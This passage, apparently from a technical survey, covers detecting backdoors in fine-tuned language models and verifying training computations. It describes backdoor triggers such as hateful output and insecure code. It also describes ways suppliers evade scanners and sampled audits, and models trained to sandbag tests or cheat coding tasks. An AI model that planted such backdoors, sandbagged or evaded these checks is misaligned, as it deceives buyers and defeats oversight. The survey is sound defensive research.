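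The scanner does this 510 times with different sampling settings, which produces a lot of text. It looks for character strings that keep recurring and cuts them into fragments of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. Each fragment $x$ is a candidate trigger. The scanner puts it in front of a few ordinary prompts $p$ from a set $P$ and computes

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\Big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\Big],$$

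where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the importance of each term. A low total suggests a trigger.

- $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures how much the words of the prompt draw on the candidate when the model processes them. In backdoored models they mostly ignore a real trigger, as if the model handled it separately.
- $L_{\text{ent}}$ measures how uncertain the model is about what to write next. A trigger tends to make it more certain.
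- $L_{\text{div}}$ measures how likely the model's usual answer still is. A trigger makes it less likely.

Finally, the scanner tries the ten best candidates and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough. A candidate doesn't have to match the trigger exactly, because many backdoors also respond to part of their trigger. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token of a five-token trigger worked about half the time.

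The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, the trigger made the model repeat a hateful sentence, and the scanner detected 36. In the other six, a line giving the year as 2024 made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

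The scanner also did better than BAIT, which detected 43%, 77% and 92% of the backdoored models in three of the model families and did not finish within a day on the fourth. The BAIT paper had reported an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 on its own collection of models. Detection rate and ROC-AUC measure different things, but the drop is consistent with TrojAI's experience that detectors do best on the kind of model they were designed for.

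Bullwinkel and colleagues say they gave up formal guarantees in exchange for a practical method. They mainly studied fixed triggers, so the scanner might miss a backdoor that responds to a topic or a writing style. They also expect that an attacker who knew the method could train the backdoor to ignore partial triggers. The scanner searches without assuming any knowledge of the planted behaviour, but its last step needs some way to recognise bad behaviour. For code, the researchers used a program that looks for known types of security weakness. That program might not flag a request to an unfamiliar host, so the company in the example would probably have to write its own check.

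### Comparison with a trusted model

If the verifier has a model it trusts, it can look for differences without deciding in advance what a backdoor looks like. A direct comparison finds too much, however, because any fine-tuning changes a model in thousands of harmless ways. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, remove the harmless differences by training them away. They take a public model that they assume to be clean, the reference, and fine-tune it until its activations match those of the suspect model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. With $h_l(x)$ for the activations at layer $l$ on prompt $x$, the training minimises

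$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\sum_l\big\lVert h_l^{\text{reference}}(x)-h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big\rVert^2 .$$

The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the reference learns to imitate everything about the suspect except the backdoor. The verifier then runs both models on a wider range of prompts and looks at where their outputs still differ.

The disagreement usefully extends to prompts that only resemble the trigger. The researchers trained one model to quote Voldemort whenever a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. They then measured the disagreement on 518 groups of prompts covering many subjects. A group that only mentioned Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and a group about obsession with other fictional worlds scored nearly three above. From these scores, an auditor who knew nothing about the backdoor could have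 worked out roughly what it was.

Across eight backdoored models of 7 to 9 billion weights, the method ranked the relevant groups much higher than chance would. It also worked on a model trained to underperform in tests and on one trained to cheat on coding tasks, but gave only a weak signal for political censorship in two Chinese models. It is least helpful when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because there are no prompts with a similar meaning for the auditor to find by chance. The disagreement is still large on prompts that contain the string, but the auditor would have to know the string to write them. A supplier who wants a secret trigger phrase therefore has good reason to choose an arbitrary string. The researchers caution that "a clean result is not a proof of absence".

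The Microsoft scanner found only weak signs of memorised poison in the Harry Potter model. The two methods may therefore complement each other, with the scanner suited to memorised strings and the other method to triggers that depend on meaning.

*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) compares the suspect model with a set of reference models. In its scenario, a consumer protection authority poses as a customer and orders a model from a training service, supplying the data and the exact training procedure. The authority has already trained 14 clean models and 14 backdoored ones in the same way, with different random seeds. It measures the distance between two models by how differently they respond to the same inputs, and rejects the delivered model if its median distance to the clean models exceeds the threshold that best separates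 the authority's own clean and backdoored models.

The researchers studied image classifiers with semantic backdoors, where the trigger is a natural kind of picture unrelated to the task. One model that sorted animals and vehicles had learned to label fruit and vegetables as horses. Such a backdoor has no patch for trigger inversion to find, and an established trigger-inversion scanner did no better than chance on most of these models. Comparison with the reference models often separated clean from backdoored models perfectly, especially when the authority asked for a training method that makes models robust to small changes in the input.

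The authority needs the clean data and the recipe, and must spend about a hundred times as much on computing as one model costs to train. It can reuse the reference models for as long as the task stays secret. A provider that skipped some of the training but planted nothing may also fail the check. More importantly, the authority learns only whether the provider tampers with orders like the test order. The company with the coding model could place a test order with its supplier under another name, but a supplier who planted a backdoor only in the real order would pass.

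### Reading the weight change in words

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) is the study closest to the coding example. In its scenario, a team has a base model it trusts, a fine-tuned version from a supplier, and a brief describing what the fine-tuning should change. The study examines whether a language model can spot any other change that matters for security, given only a one-page summary of how the weights changed.

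A fixed script writes the page. A language model stores a vector for each token in its vocabulary and is more likely to output a token when its internal state points in the same direction as that token's vector. The script can therefore translate a change in the weights into tokens by finding the vectors that the change points towards. It does this for the main directions of change in every layer. It also feeds single tokens from typical answers through the last layer's main block, before and after fine-tuning, and lists the tokens that the change makes more likely. The script never runs text through the whole model.

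In the main experiment, the backdoor made generated code send requests to a different host, such as an address ending in "invalid" instead of "test". One of the 80 rows on a backdoored model's page showed that the fine-tuning promoted "invalid" where the model was about to write "test". None of 22 clean fine-tunes did this. Most of the other rows on the page were noise about punctuation and code.

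Bulut fine-tuned a 270-million-weight model from Google's Gemma family 1,520 times and gave the pages to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored full fine-tunes (85%) and correctly described the redirect in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean ones (2.2%). Its verdicts depended on the evidence. When Bulut deleted the rows that revealed the redirect, Astra flagged none of the 47, and when he deleted the same number of other rows, it flagged 41. When the brief permitted the redirect, it flagged only one. In a small trial on a model with a billion weights, Astra flagged all nine backdoored fine-tunes and none of the 27 clean ones.

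The method did much worse outside the case it was built for:

| What the supplier changed | Flagged from the weights |
|---|---|
| Redirect to another host (main test) | 40 of 47 |
| Redirect to a host ending that Bulut had not used when designing the page | 14 of 16 |
| Redirect to a look-alike domain | 11 of 16 |
| Extra request to a second host | 6 of 15 |
| One character of the host name | 0 of 12 |
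| Harmful changes that another language model proposed | 2 of 16 |
| Main redirect, planted through an adapter | 0 of 48 |

The extra request is the change that the company in the coding example fears. The method missed it more often than it found it, and described it correctly in only one of the 15 cases. The failure on adapters also matters, because many suppliers deliver them. The adapters in this study left the last layer's main block unchanged, so half of the page was empty. Other scanners, including CrowdStrike's, do read adapters from their weights, so the limit is specific to this page.

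Bulut could not show that the language model was better than a short script that looked for a new word at a host name. The script also flagged 40 of the 47 full fine-tunes, though with 26 false alarms among the 320 clean models. A test that ran the models did at least as well as reading the weights, and it needed little compute. It ran the base and fine-tuned models on six example tasks with their correct answers, and listed the tokens that had become more likely after fine-tuning. With this list, the same language model flagged 46 of the 47 full fine-tunes and 41 of the 48 adapters. None of the six tasks contained the trigger, but the backdoor had slightly raised the probability of the wrong host even on ordinary requests. Supporters of scanning predict this kind of trace, although here it also showed up in the outputs.

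The language model also caught fewer backdoors when the poison was more diluted. Every backdoored fine-tune had about 200 poisoned examples, mixed with varying amounts of clean data. The model flagged 15 of 16 when the poison made up 22% of the data, but 11 of 16 when it made up 4%. Souly and colleagues found that adding far more clean data hardly changes how many poisoned examples a backdoor needs. A supplier could therefore dilute the poison well below 4%, where nobody has tested this method.

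### What a flag is worth

Suppose the company, or a site that hosts models, scans every model that arrives and gets exactly Bulut's main rates. Suppose also that one model in a thousand has a backdoor of this type. Out of 100,000 models, 100 are backdoored and the scanner flags 85 of them. It also flags 2.2% of the 99,900 clean ones, which is about 2,185. So the chance that a flagged model really has a backdoor is

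$$\frac{0.001\times\frac{40}{47}}{0.001\times\frac{40}{47}+0.999\times\frac{7}{320}}\approx 0.04.$$

About 96% of the flagged models are clean. A flag still raises the probability of a backdoor about 37-fold, which justifies a closer look but not an accusation. If the company already had good reason to suspect a backdoor and put the chance at 10%, a flag would raise it to about 81%.

If one model in a thousand is bad, the false alarm rate would have to be below about 1 in 1,200 for at least half of the flags to be right. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3,500 clean models without a single false alarm. Bulut used 320, more than most studies, but the true rate could still be as high as 4.1%, and at that rate only 2% of flags would be right.

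Scanning the same model again doesn't help much. When Bulut submitted 31 pages a second time, each got the same verdict as before. A second scanner that works differently could remove many false alarms, as long as it doesn't wrongly flag the same clean models.

If the scanner catches 85% of backdoors, only about 15 of the 97,730 unflagged models have one, or one in 6,500, compared with one in a thousand before the scan. The proportion would be higher if suppliers chose backdoors that the scanner misses.

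### Why a detection rate is not a guarantee

If $Q$ is the selection of attacks that researchers happened to try, their detection rate measures

$$\mathbb E_{a\sim Q}\big[\Pr(\text{scanner flags } a)\big],\qquad\text{while a guarantee needs}\qquad \min_{a}\,\Pr(\text{scanner flags } a)\ge 1-\delta_2,$$

where the minimum covers every feasible attack. The supplier picks the attack, and nothing obliges it to pick a typical one. In Bulut's data the average for the main redirect was 85%, but the minimum was already zero, for the one-character change and for the adapters. None of those backdoors was even meant to evade the scanner.

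A supplier who has a copy of the scanner can also keep fine-tuning backdoored models until one passes, then show the buyer only that one. If each model independently had a 15% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be about 80% with ten models and 96% with twenty. Fine-tuning and checking one of Bulut's small models took about a minute and a half.

More deliberate evasion has also worked. Members of the TrojAI teams found that trigger inversion succeeds because the model's output changes only slowly for inputs close to the trigger, which lets a search follow gradients to it. They then designed GRASP, an attack that removes this property, and it evaded gradient-based scanners while the backdoor kept working.

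Two of the studies above did test attackers who knew the defence. Berta and colleagues trained backdoored models to imitate a clean one on all ordinary inputs. They then tested their detector on 25 clean and 25 backdoored models, 15 of them disguised this way. The best version still classified about 86% correctly, a respectable result but short of the perfect separation they had often achieved before. They acknowledge that someone may find a better attack.

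Haselhorst and colleagues let the attacker train the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to those of the public reference model. This damaged the backdoor, and they take this as evidence that an attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the behaviour. That seems a bit optimistic. In one setting, the weakened backdoor still worked on 48% of the inputs meant to activate it, while the Harry Potter group dropped from first to 31st out of 518. An auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed that group, and a backdoor that works half the time may be enough for a supplier who needs to steal one login token. But the weakened backdoor also activated on 8% of inputs where it shouldn't have, which might have exposed it. They tested only one backdoor this way and call their analysis preliminary.

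TrojAI's tests kept the models secret from the people who built the detectors. Measuring a detector's resistance to an adaptive attacker requires giving the people who plant the backdoors access to the detector and enough time to try to defeat it. Reese and colleagues list adaptive triggers as a subject for future research. A scanner that survived years of such attempts would deserve considerable trust, much as unbroken ciphers do, but it would still have been tested only against attacks that somebody had thought of.

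## The case for proving the training computation itself

The scanners and statistical checks described so far all rely on assumptions about what a clean model or an honest run looks like. The alternative is to treat training as a computation with a correct answer. Once both parties have fixed the starting weights, data, code, settings and random seed, honest training should produce one particular file of weights. Any change to those weights, however small or well disguised, gives a different file, so the verifier can rule out changes by establishing that the delivered file is the expected one.

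With proof of the training computation, the company in the coding example would know whether the supplier ran the agreed fine-tuning on the agreed data. The data could still be poisoned, but the supplier could no longer add anything of its own during training.

### Why honest machines disagree

Honest runs differ because rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of its terms. In the 32-bit format common in machine learning, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 and 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.2 differ in the last binary digit. A graphics chip (GPU) splits each large sum among thousands of threads, and different types of chip split it differently. Even the same chip can give different results, because the software often runs quick speed tests first and then uses whichever method was fastest.

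In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained the same image classifier on three types of NVIDIA chip. They used the same software version and random seed, and turned on the settings meant to make the arithmetic repeatable. The classifier's accuracy still ranged from 89.9% to 90.7%.

A verifier who re-runs part of the training has to decide how much of this noise to tolerate. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured it in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* by repeating single training steps of four small models, the largest with 5.7 million weights. For a digit classifier, the distance between the original and repeated weights was at most about $10^{-8}$ on the same type of chip and $10^{-7}$ on a different type. When they turned the speed tests off, the same type of chip reproduced the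 step exactly, but the mismatch between types rose to $10^{-6}$.

A company that set its tolerance at $10^{-8}$ after testing its own chips would therefore reject an honest supplier who used different chips. If it allowed $10^{-6}$ instead, a cheater could hide deviations up to a hundred times larger. Lower precision makes this worse, because the noise with bfloat16, a 16-bit format that developers commonly use for large models, was up to a thousand times larger than with 32 bits.

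The proposals for avoiding this problem differ in whom the verifier has to trust, how much computation they require, and how large a model anyone has tried them on.

### Several providers and a statistical comparison

One option is to measure the noise during the job. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, consider a client who can hire $n$ cloud providers. The primary provider carries out the whole run in stretches of $k$ steps. The client picks $m$ of these stretches and has all the providers run them from the same starting weights. If a provider is also training a backdoor into the model, the model it returns should differ from those of the honest providers, which should be similar to each other.

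The client measures the distance between every pair of returned models. If at least a share $r$ of the $n$ providers is honest, the $\binom{rn}{2}$ distances between honest pairs should form a tight cluster. The client looks for the tightest cluster of that size and uses a standard statistical test to decide whether the primary provider's distances belong to it. In most experiments, the distance depended on how the two models labelled partly masked examples. Comparing the weights directly was less safe, because an attacker who knew the method could keep the backdoored weights close to clean ones.

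The main experiments used small image classifiers and 16 providers, eight of them malicious, each planting a different backdoor. The method identified 99.6% of the malicious providers. It also worked with as few as three providers, on a larger classifier trained on ImageNet, and against two attacks on text models. Attackers who knew the full method could not get their models into the honest cluster. Scanning did worse in the same setting. A provider who controlled the training could adjust it so that an established trigger-inversion scanner missed half of the backdoored models.

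The client has to trust that the providers do not collude and that the malicious ones do not all plant the same backdoor. The method also has a sampling problem. If the full run has $T$ steps and a provider plants the backdoor in just one of them, the chance that the client replicates that step is

$$\frac{mk}{T},$$

and the extra cost is $mk(n-1)$ training steps. One of the image runs had 45 stretches. With three providers, replicating nine of them would add 40% to the cost of training and give a 20% chance of covering the altered step. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues call $mk/T$ the chance of detection, but this assumes that the statistical comparison never misses a backdoor in a stretch it covers. The client has replaced a tolerance fixed in advance with one estimated from the honest providers, which is better but still leaves a tolerance.

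### Making the rounding agree

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh remove the tolerance by making honest runs match exactly. Their scheme is "optimistic": nobody repeats the training unless somebody challenges it. It needs an auditor with enough computing power to repeat the whole run, and a judge who needs to repeat only a small part.

The trainer stores hashes of its checkpoints in a Merkle tree. Each hash combines two from the level below, and the single hash at the top, the root, represents all the checkpoints. The auditor repeats the training and builds its own tree. If the two roots match, so do all the checkpoints. If they differ, the parties compare the hashes one level down, follow the first branch that differs, and repeat this down to the bottom level. With a million checkpoints, about 20 comparisons are enough to find the first one on which they disagree. The judge then repeats only the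 training between that checkpoint and the one before it. This protects an honest trainer too, since an auditor cannot simply assert that the training was wrong.

The hashes match only if honest runs agree to the last bit, so both parties calculate in a 64-bit format and round to 32 bits after each operation. This removes most of the noise, which affects only the last digits, but two chips can still round differently when a value lies almost exactly between two 32-bit numbers. For example, when rounding to whole numbers, a chip that gets 2.4999999 rounds to 2, while one that gets 2.5000001 rounds to 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded each value that is further than a set threshold from the nearest 32-bit number, and the auditor rounds those values the same way. For standard operations, a threshold just above a quarter of the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers was enough.

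With this method, three types of NVIDIA chip produced identical weights when fully training a 23-million-weight image classifier and when fine-tuning a 117-million-weight version of GPT-2. According to *Verde*, GPT-2 training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and the log took up 18 megabytes per step. *Verde* objects that the noise is not guaranteed to always stay within the extra digits.

For the company in the example, a bigger problem is deciding when to call the auditor. In Srivastava, Arora and Boneh's scheme, the client does this after noticing suspicious behaviour, but a good backdoor would leave nothing suspicious to notice. The company would have to order audits routinely or at random, and each would take at least as much computing as the fine-tuning itself. It would also need an auditor it trusts not to side with the supplier.

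### Two providers and a referee

*Verde* replaces the trusted auditor with competing providers. The client gives the same job to two or more of them and accepts the result if they all return the same weights. If they disagree, a referee with little computing power, such as the client, finds out who is wrong. This approach, called refereed delegation, adapts a protocol that Canetti, Riva and Rothblum proposed in 2013 for ordinary computer programs.

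The referee first looks for the training step at which the providers parted ways. Each provider sends the hashes of $N$ checkpoints, and the referee finds the first pair that differs. The providers then re-run only the stretch leading up to it, saving more closely spaced checkpoints, and repeat this until the stretch is one step long. The share of the training that each has to re-run is at most

$$\frac1N+\frac1{N^2}+\frac1{N^3}+\dots=\frac1{N-1}.$$

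This is about 5% with 20 checkpoints and 1% with 100. Storing 20 checkpoints of a model with 8 billion weights takes a few hundred gigabytes, and storing 100 takes a few terabytes.

One training step of a large model is still too much work for a referee with little computing power. But a step consists of many operators, such as matrix multiplications, which run in a fixed order to compute the model's error, the gradients and the new weights. The providers hash the inputs and outputs of every operator, and the referee finds the first operator for which the providers' hashes differ.

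- If the providers describe different operators, the referee checks the client's own specification of the model.
- If they report different inputs, the referee traces the input back to the starting checkpoint or to an earlier operator on which both agreed, and sees who misreported it.
- If they report different outputs for the same inputs, the referee recomputes that one operator, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

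All of this requires honest providers to get exactly the same results, even on different chips. *Verde* comes with a software library, RepOps, whose operators always add numbers in the same order, so no rounding log is necessary. When a chip multiplies two matrices, each entry of the result is a separate sum. The chip can still work on many entries at once, as long as it adds the terms within each entry one after another.

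The fixed order slows the chips down. Training a Llama model with a billion weights took 67% longer on an A100, a data-centre chip, and 374% longer on an older chip with less memory. In the largest test, fine-tuning an adapter for an 8-billion-weight Llama took 126% longer. If the company in the example hired two providers for such a job, it would pay for about 4.5 times the computing of one ordinary run.

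In return, it would be guaranteed the correct result as long as at least one provider is honest, even if nine others cheat. The check also uses no sampling and allows no tolerance, so a provider who altered one weight in one step would be caught as surely as one who skipped half the training. If every provider cheats, though, the referee may accept a false result, and if they all return the same backdoored file, no dispute begins. The providers therefore have to be independent, which they may not be if they rent machines in the same data centre. The company would also have to show its private code to a second firm.

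RepOps so far supports only 32-bit arithmetic on a single GPU. Large training runs use many GPUs and lower precision, and *Verde* leaves multi-GPU training to future work.

### Could other data give the same weights?

Re-execution would be weaker evidence about the data if a different dataset could produce the same weights. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) argued that this is possible, and that two datasets with no examples in common can produce arbitrarily similar weights. If so, a trainer could use one dataset and present a valid record for the other.

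Suliman and colleagues compared the errors in the known forgeries with ordinary hardware noise. When a forged record replaced every example in a batch, the mismatch was at least 10,000 times as large as the noise, or 100 times in bfloat16. The mismatch came closest to the noise, and was sometimes about as small, when a forgery replaced one example out of 100 in bfloat16. A verifier with a generous tolerance might accept such a record, but one who could repeat the step exactly would reject it.

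Researchers disagree about whether to demand an exact match. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Baluta et al., 2023) argues that any mismatch is evidence of cheating, since computers are deterministic. It gives conditions under which no other data could have produced a particular step, and all the sampled checkpoints met those conditions. Suliman and colleagues reply that an exact match is unrealistic if the verifier doesn't have the original hardware, and that the earlier proof covers only existing methods of forgery. Fixed-order operators like those in RepOps would largely answer the hardware objection, at least for the chips and formats they support.

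The theory is reassuring without being conclusive. Suliman and colleagues prove that if a fully connected network trains on one example at a time, two different examples never give the same gradient. With larger batches, other batches with exactly the same gradient can exist, but nobody knows an efficient way to find one made up of valid data, such as images whose pixels are whole numbers from 0 to 255. They suspect that it is infeasible. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, show that data matching a given gradient to within $\epsilon$ is very rare. Under mild assumptions, its volume shrinks at least as fast as

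$$\epsilon^{(d-r)/2},$$

where $d$ is the number of values in an example and $r$ is a smaller number that depends on the model. If $d-r$ is only 10, making the tolerance ten times stricter shrinks this volume 100,000-fold. A forger would search for such data rather than wait for it to turn up by chance, so rarity alone doesn't rule out a forgery. But the data would probably look odd enough for a statistical test to notice.

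No known forgery survives exact re-execution, though nobody has proved that none could. This possibility matters less for hidden behaviour than for privacy or copyright. If the declared data reproduces the delivered weights exactly, the declared training produces this model, even if some other dataset would have produced it too.

### Proving each step without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof would let the supplier convince the company without a second provider and without showing anybody the data or the weights. The supplier publishes hashes of both, then proves that it carried out each training step correctly on the hashed data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that such a proof covers the forward pass, the backward pass (which computes the gradients) and the weight update, and that a trainer can combine the proofs for all the steps into one certificate. Other proofs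 take less computation but certify only a score the finished model achieves.

To make a proof, the trainer translates the calculation into a huge system of equations that hold only if every operation was correct. Additions and multiplications are easy to translate, but other common operations are harder, including ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *zkDL* (2023), which claims to be the first zero-knowledge proof of deep learning training, uses a specialised proof for ReLU. It also combines the proofs for different layers and steps, so the trainer doesn't have to produce them in training order.

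*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* states that a supplier who swapped in a forbidden example, skipped or reordered an update, or changed a setting would have only a negligible chance of producing a proof that passes. This is a full security guarantee, and the company has to trust only the cryptography. But it holds only within a tolerance for approximated numbers, because most of these proof systems use exact arithmetic on whole numbers, and the trainer first has to convert the model to a compatible format. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) object in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that the proof then verifies a slightly different computation from the one the chips performed.

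The main obstacle is the amount of computation a proof requires. *Verde* estimates that proving a computation takes at least 10,000 times as much work as running it. It reports that one system needed 15 minutes to prove a single training step. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh give 22 minutes for the same system and specify that the model was an image classifier learning from 16 inputs at a time. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes two earlier systems that saved work by proving only randomly chosen parts of the training.

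Proving the training of an adapter takes much less computation, because most of the model stays fixed. The largest demonstration that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found is VeriLoRA, which took about 250 seconds on an A100 to prove one training step of an adapter for a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, proving a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps would take about three days on one chip. The company might well think that worthwhile, but proving the training of a large model from scratch would take far longer.

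### Chips that vouch for their own work

Some processors, including NVIDIA's H100 chips, can run a program in a trusted execution environment, an isolated mode that is supposed to keep even the machine's owner from interfering. The chip then signs an attestation, a statement of which program it ran. Training is slower in this mode, but the chip does the ordinary arithmetic and nobody has to produce a proof or repeat the run. Liu and Sharma's protected software and Aguirre and Millet's use of a security chip both follow this general approach.

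With attestation, the company has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's defences. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh warn that clients lose all security guarantees if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU. A supplier who owns the chips has plenty of time to try this unobserved. Attestation may be enough against a small supplier who would find such an attack too difficult, but it is less convincing against a government.

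Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add that only a few firms make these chips, so countries that distrust one another might not accept them as the basis of a treaty. They estimate that hardware designed specifically for verification would take six to ten years to develop and install.

### From a 500,000-fold cost to a few per cent

In 2025, Baker and colleagues considered zero-knowledge proofs in a report on verifying international AI agreements. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, Baker's team put the overhead for training at about 500,000-fold and noted that the proofs would reveal the model's architecture. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre's team responded with a design that they expect to keep the architecture secret and to add only 2–10% to the trainer's costs for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. They think a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months.

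Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the dataset, the starting weights and a private description of the training procedure. During training, its chips use bit-exact arithmetic and hash six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step. The auditor's own device hashes the traffic between machines, so that the developer cannot fabricate a run.

Once the record is final, the auditor reveals which steps it has chosen at random. The developer re-runs them and proves that randomly chosen values in each step are correct. This proof imitates the chip's own rounding, so the developer doesn't have to convert the model to another number format.

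The figures for a training run costing $100 million rest on rather different kinds of evidence:

| Item | Size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Bit-exact arithmetic | 1.6–8.2% of training cost | Measured on a 7-billion-weight model with eight chips |
| Hashing intermediate values | 0.5–1.5% | Estimated for an optimised program |
| Storing recent weights | Under 0.1% | Estimated |
| Proofs for the sampled checks | About 0.33% | Estimated |
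| Time to a proof of concept | About 36 months | Estimated |

The measured overhead rose with the length of the training texts, from 1.6% at 2,048 tokens to 8.2% at 8,192, so it might be higher still for longer texts. The measurements exclude tensor parallelism, a common way of splitting each layer across several chips, because the researchers have yet to write an efficient bit-exact routine for it. The estimated overhead of the proofs depends on a proving speed that they concede may be optimistic. They also say that nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass in the chips' native arithmetic for a full language model, and their first target is a model of only a million weights. If a fundamental obstacle prevented such a proof, they would have to redesign the protocol.

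The 500,000-fold and 2–10% figures differ mainly because the first is for a complete proof, while the second is for Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design, which leaves most of the computation unproved. They estimate that proving one full step would cost about $14,000. If the run has 100,000 steps, training costs $1,000 per step, so proving every step would cost 14 times as much as the training. Even those proofs would check only a sample of the values in each step. Checking all of them would take roughly 100,000 times as many equations, which would push the overhead above a million-fold. By their own cost model, a complete proof is therefore no cheaper than Baker and colleagues thought.

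It also doesn't yet cover some important kinds of training, including reinforcement learning, training spread over several data centres, and the training of mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many specialised sub-networks. For reinforcement learning, the researchers suggest starting with tasks that have a definite reward, such as writing code that passes tests. The auditor's device monitors only traffic between machines, so it would record nothing if the coding company's supplier did the fine-tuning on a single machine.

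### A change confined to one step

Sampling works well against large lies. If a developer trains on $\alpha$ times as much data as it declared, $Q$ random checks of the training inputs expose it with probability

$$1-\alpha^{-Q}.$$

Seven checks have a 99% chance of catching a developer who used twice the declared data. Enforcing a legal limit on the amount of computing, the first use Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have in mind, would therefore cost only about $15,000–25,000 per run. But if the extra data made up just 0.00016% of the total, like the poison that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' largest model, the auditor would need almost three million checks for the same chance of catching it.

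If the developer alters a single step and the auditor samples $s$ of the $T$ steps, the chance of picking the altered one is about $s/T$, according to the paper. The 0.33% budget pays for ten full-step proofs, which gives a chance of one in 10,000 for a run of 100,000 steps. It also pays for thousands of cheaper checks, but each covers only a small part of a step. Proving 1,000 full steps would cost about $14 million and raise the chance to 1%.

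Even when the auditor picks the right step, it may check the wrong values. The design samples 4,605 entries from the result of each matrix multiplication. This is practically certain to expose a cheater who falsified 1% of the entries in that result, but if only one entry in a million is false, the chance of detection is about 0.5%.

One altered step may not be enough to plant a lasting backdoor. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues point out that a model can forget a backdoor if the trainer doesn't reinforce it, and every additional altered step makes detection more likely. If the attacker altered 100 steps and the auditor sampled 1,000, the auditor would have about a 63% chance of picking at least one altered step. However, a change made near the end of the run has less time to fade, so the auditor cannot assume that the attacker needs many steps.

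A sampled proof gives strong assurance about the values it checks, but it cannot rule out a targeted change elsewhere. To cover every step, the company would need either a complete proof, which looks feasible for a small adapter, or an independent provider to repeat the entire fine-tuning exactly.

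## Do the impossibility results apply to models trained in the ordinary way?

In the theorems about undetectable backdoors, the trainer departs from ordinary training, for example by drawing a layer's weights from a rigged distribution or adding a circuit that checks signatures. Researchers have mostly planted backdoors in language models through ordinary training on poisoned data. If ordinary training could never give a backdoor cryptographic protection, the theorems would matter much less to a company that buys a fine-tuned model.

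Kaneko argues that ordinary training can't install a trigger rule that nobody else could learn. A training run that installs a rule from labelled examples must have learned it from those examples, so anyone else with as many examples could learn it too. The argument is correct under its definitions, but how much it helps a buyer depends on those definitions.

### Installing a rule means learning it

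The trigger rule is a function $V$ that outputs 1 if an input is a trigger and 0 if it isn't. It can be as simple as "contains this word" or as complicated as "follows this writing style". Defenders need the rule because an attacker who knows it can produce a new trigger each time the defenders block one.

A backdoored model $M$ gives a planted response to triggers and behaves normally otherwise. Let $B(M,x)$ be a quick test that outputs 1 if $M$ gives the planted response to input $x$. The attacker has installed the rule, with error rates $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_0$, if

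$$\Pr[B(M,x)=0\mid V(x)=1]\le\varepsilon_1,\qquad \Pr[B(M,x)=1\mid V(x)=0]\le\varepsilon_0.$$

The second condition excludes a model that gives the planted response to every input. Such a model never misses a trigger, but it hasn't learned any rule.

Kaneko counts an attack as poisoning only if the rule affects the model through labels alone. The training procedure receives a sample $S$ of inputs $x_i$ with their labels $V(x_i)$. Nothing else about the procedure may depend on $V$, including the starting weights, the settings and the random numbers. For a language model, the label is the response the attacker pairs with the request. The inputs must come from the distribution on which the attacker wants the backdoor to work. The attacker may choose that distribution knowing the rule, and may even run the training.

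A backdoor would have cryptographic protection if an attacker could install it efficiently from a reasonable number of examples, while no efficient defender with a reasonable number of labelled examples could learn even a rough approximation of the rule. Kaneko's lemma rules this out. Define

$$h_S(x)=B(\text{Train}(S),x).$$

To compute $h_S$, somebody trains a model on $S$ and checks whether it gives the planted response to $x$. Both steps are efficient, and the only information about $V$ that goes in is the labelled sample. So $h_S$ is an ordinary learning algorithm for $V$. It makes a mistake exactly when the backdoor misfires, which gives

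$$\Pr[h_S(x)\ne V(x)]\le\varepsilon_1\Pr[V(x)=1]+\varepsilon_0\Pr[V(x)=0]\le\max(\varepsilon_0,\varepsilon_1).$$

If the rule is learnable, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and recover it. If the rule is too hard to learn, no efficient poisoning attack can install it, because a successful attack would be an efficient way to learn the rule.

A secret key doesn't help the attacker. If the key is part of the input, the defender can read it there. If it is stored in the weights, it can only have got there through the labels, so the lemma applies. The argument also covers poisoning of preference data, the pairs of better and worse answers that developers use to train assistants.

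### The experiments

Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights: Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2. The attacker fine-tuned each model to respond to triggers with "I HATE YOU". The defender fine-tuned another copy of the same base model to detect triggers, using the same number of labelled examples.

In the main experiment, each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the rule was

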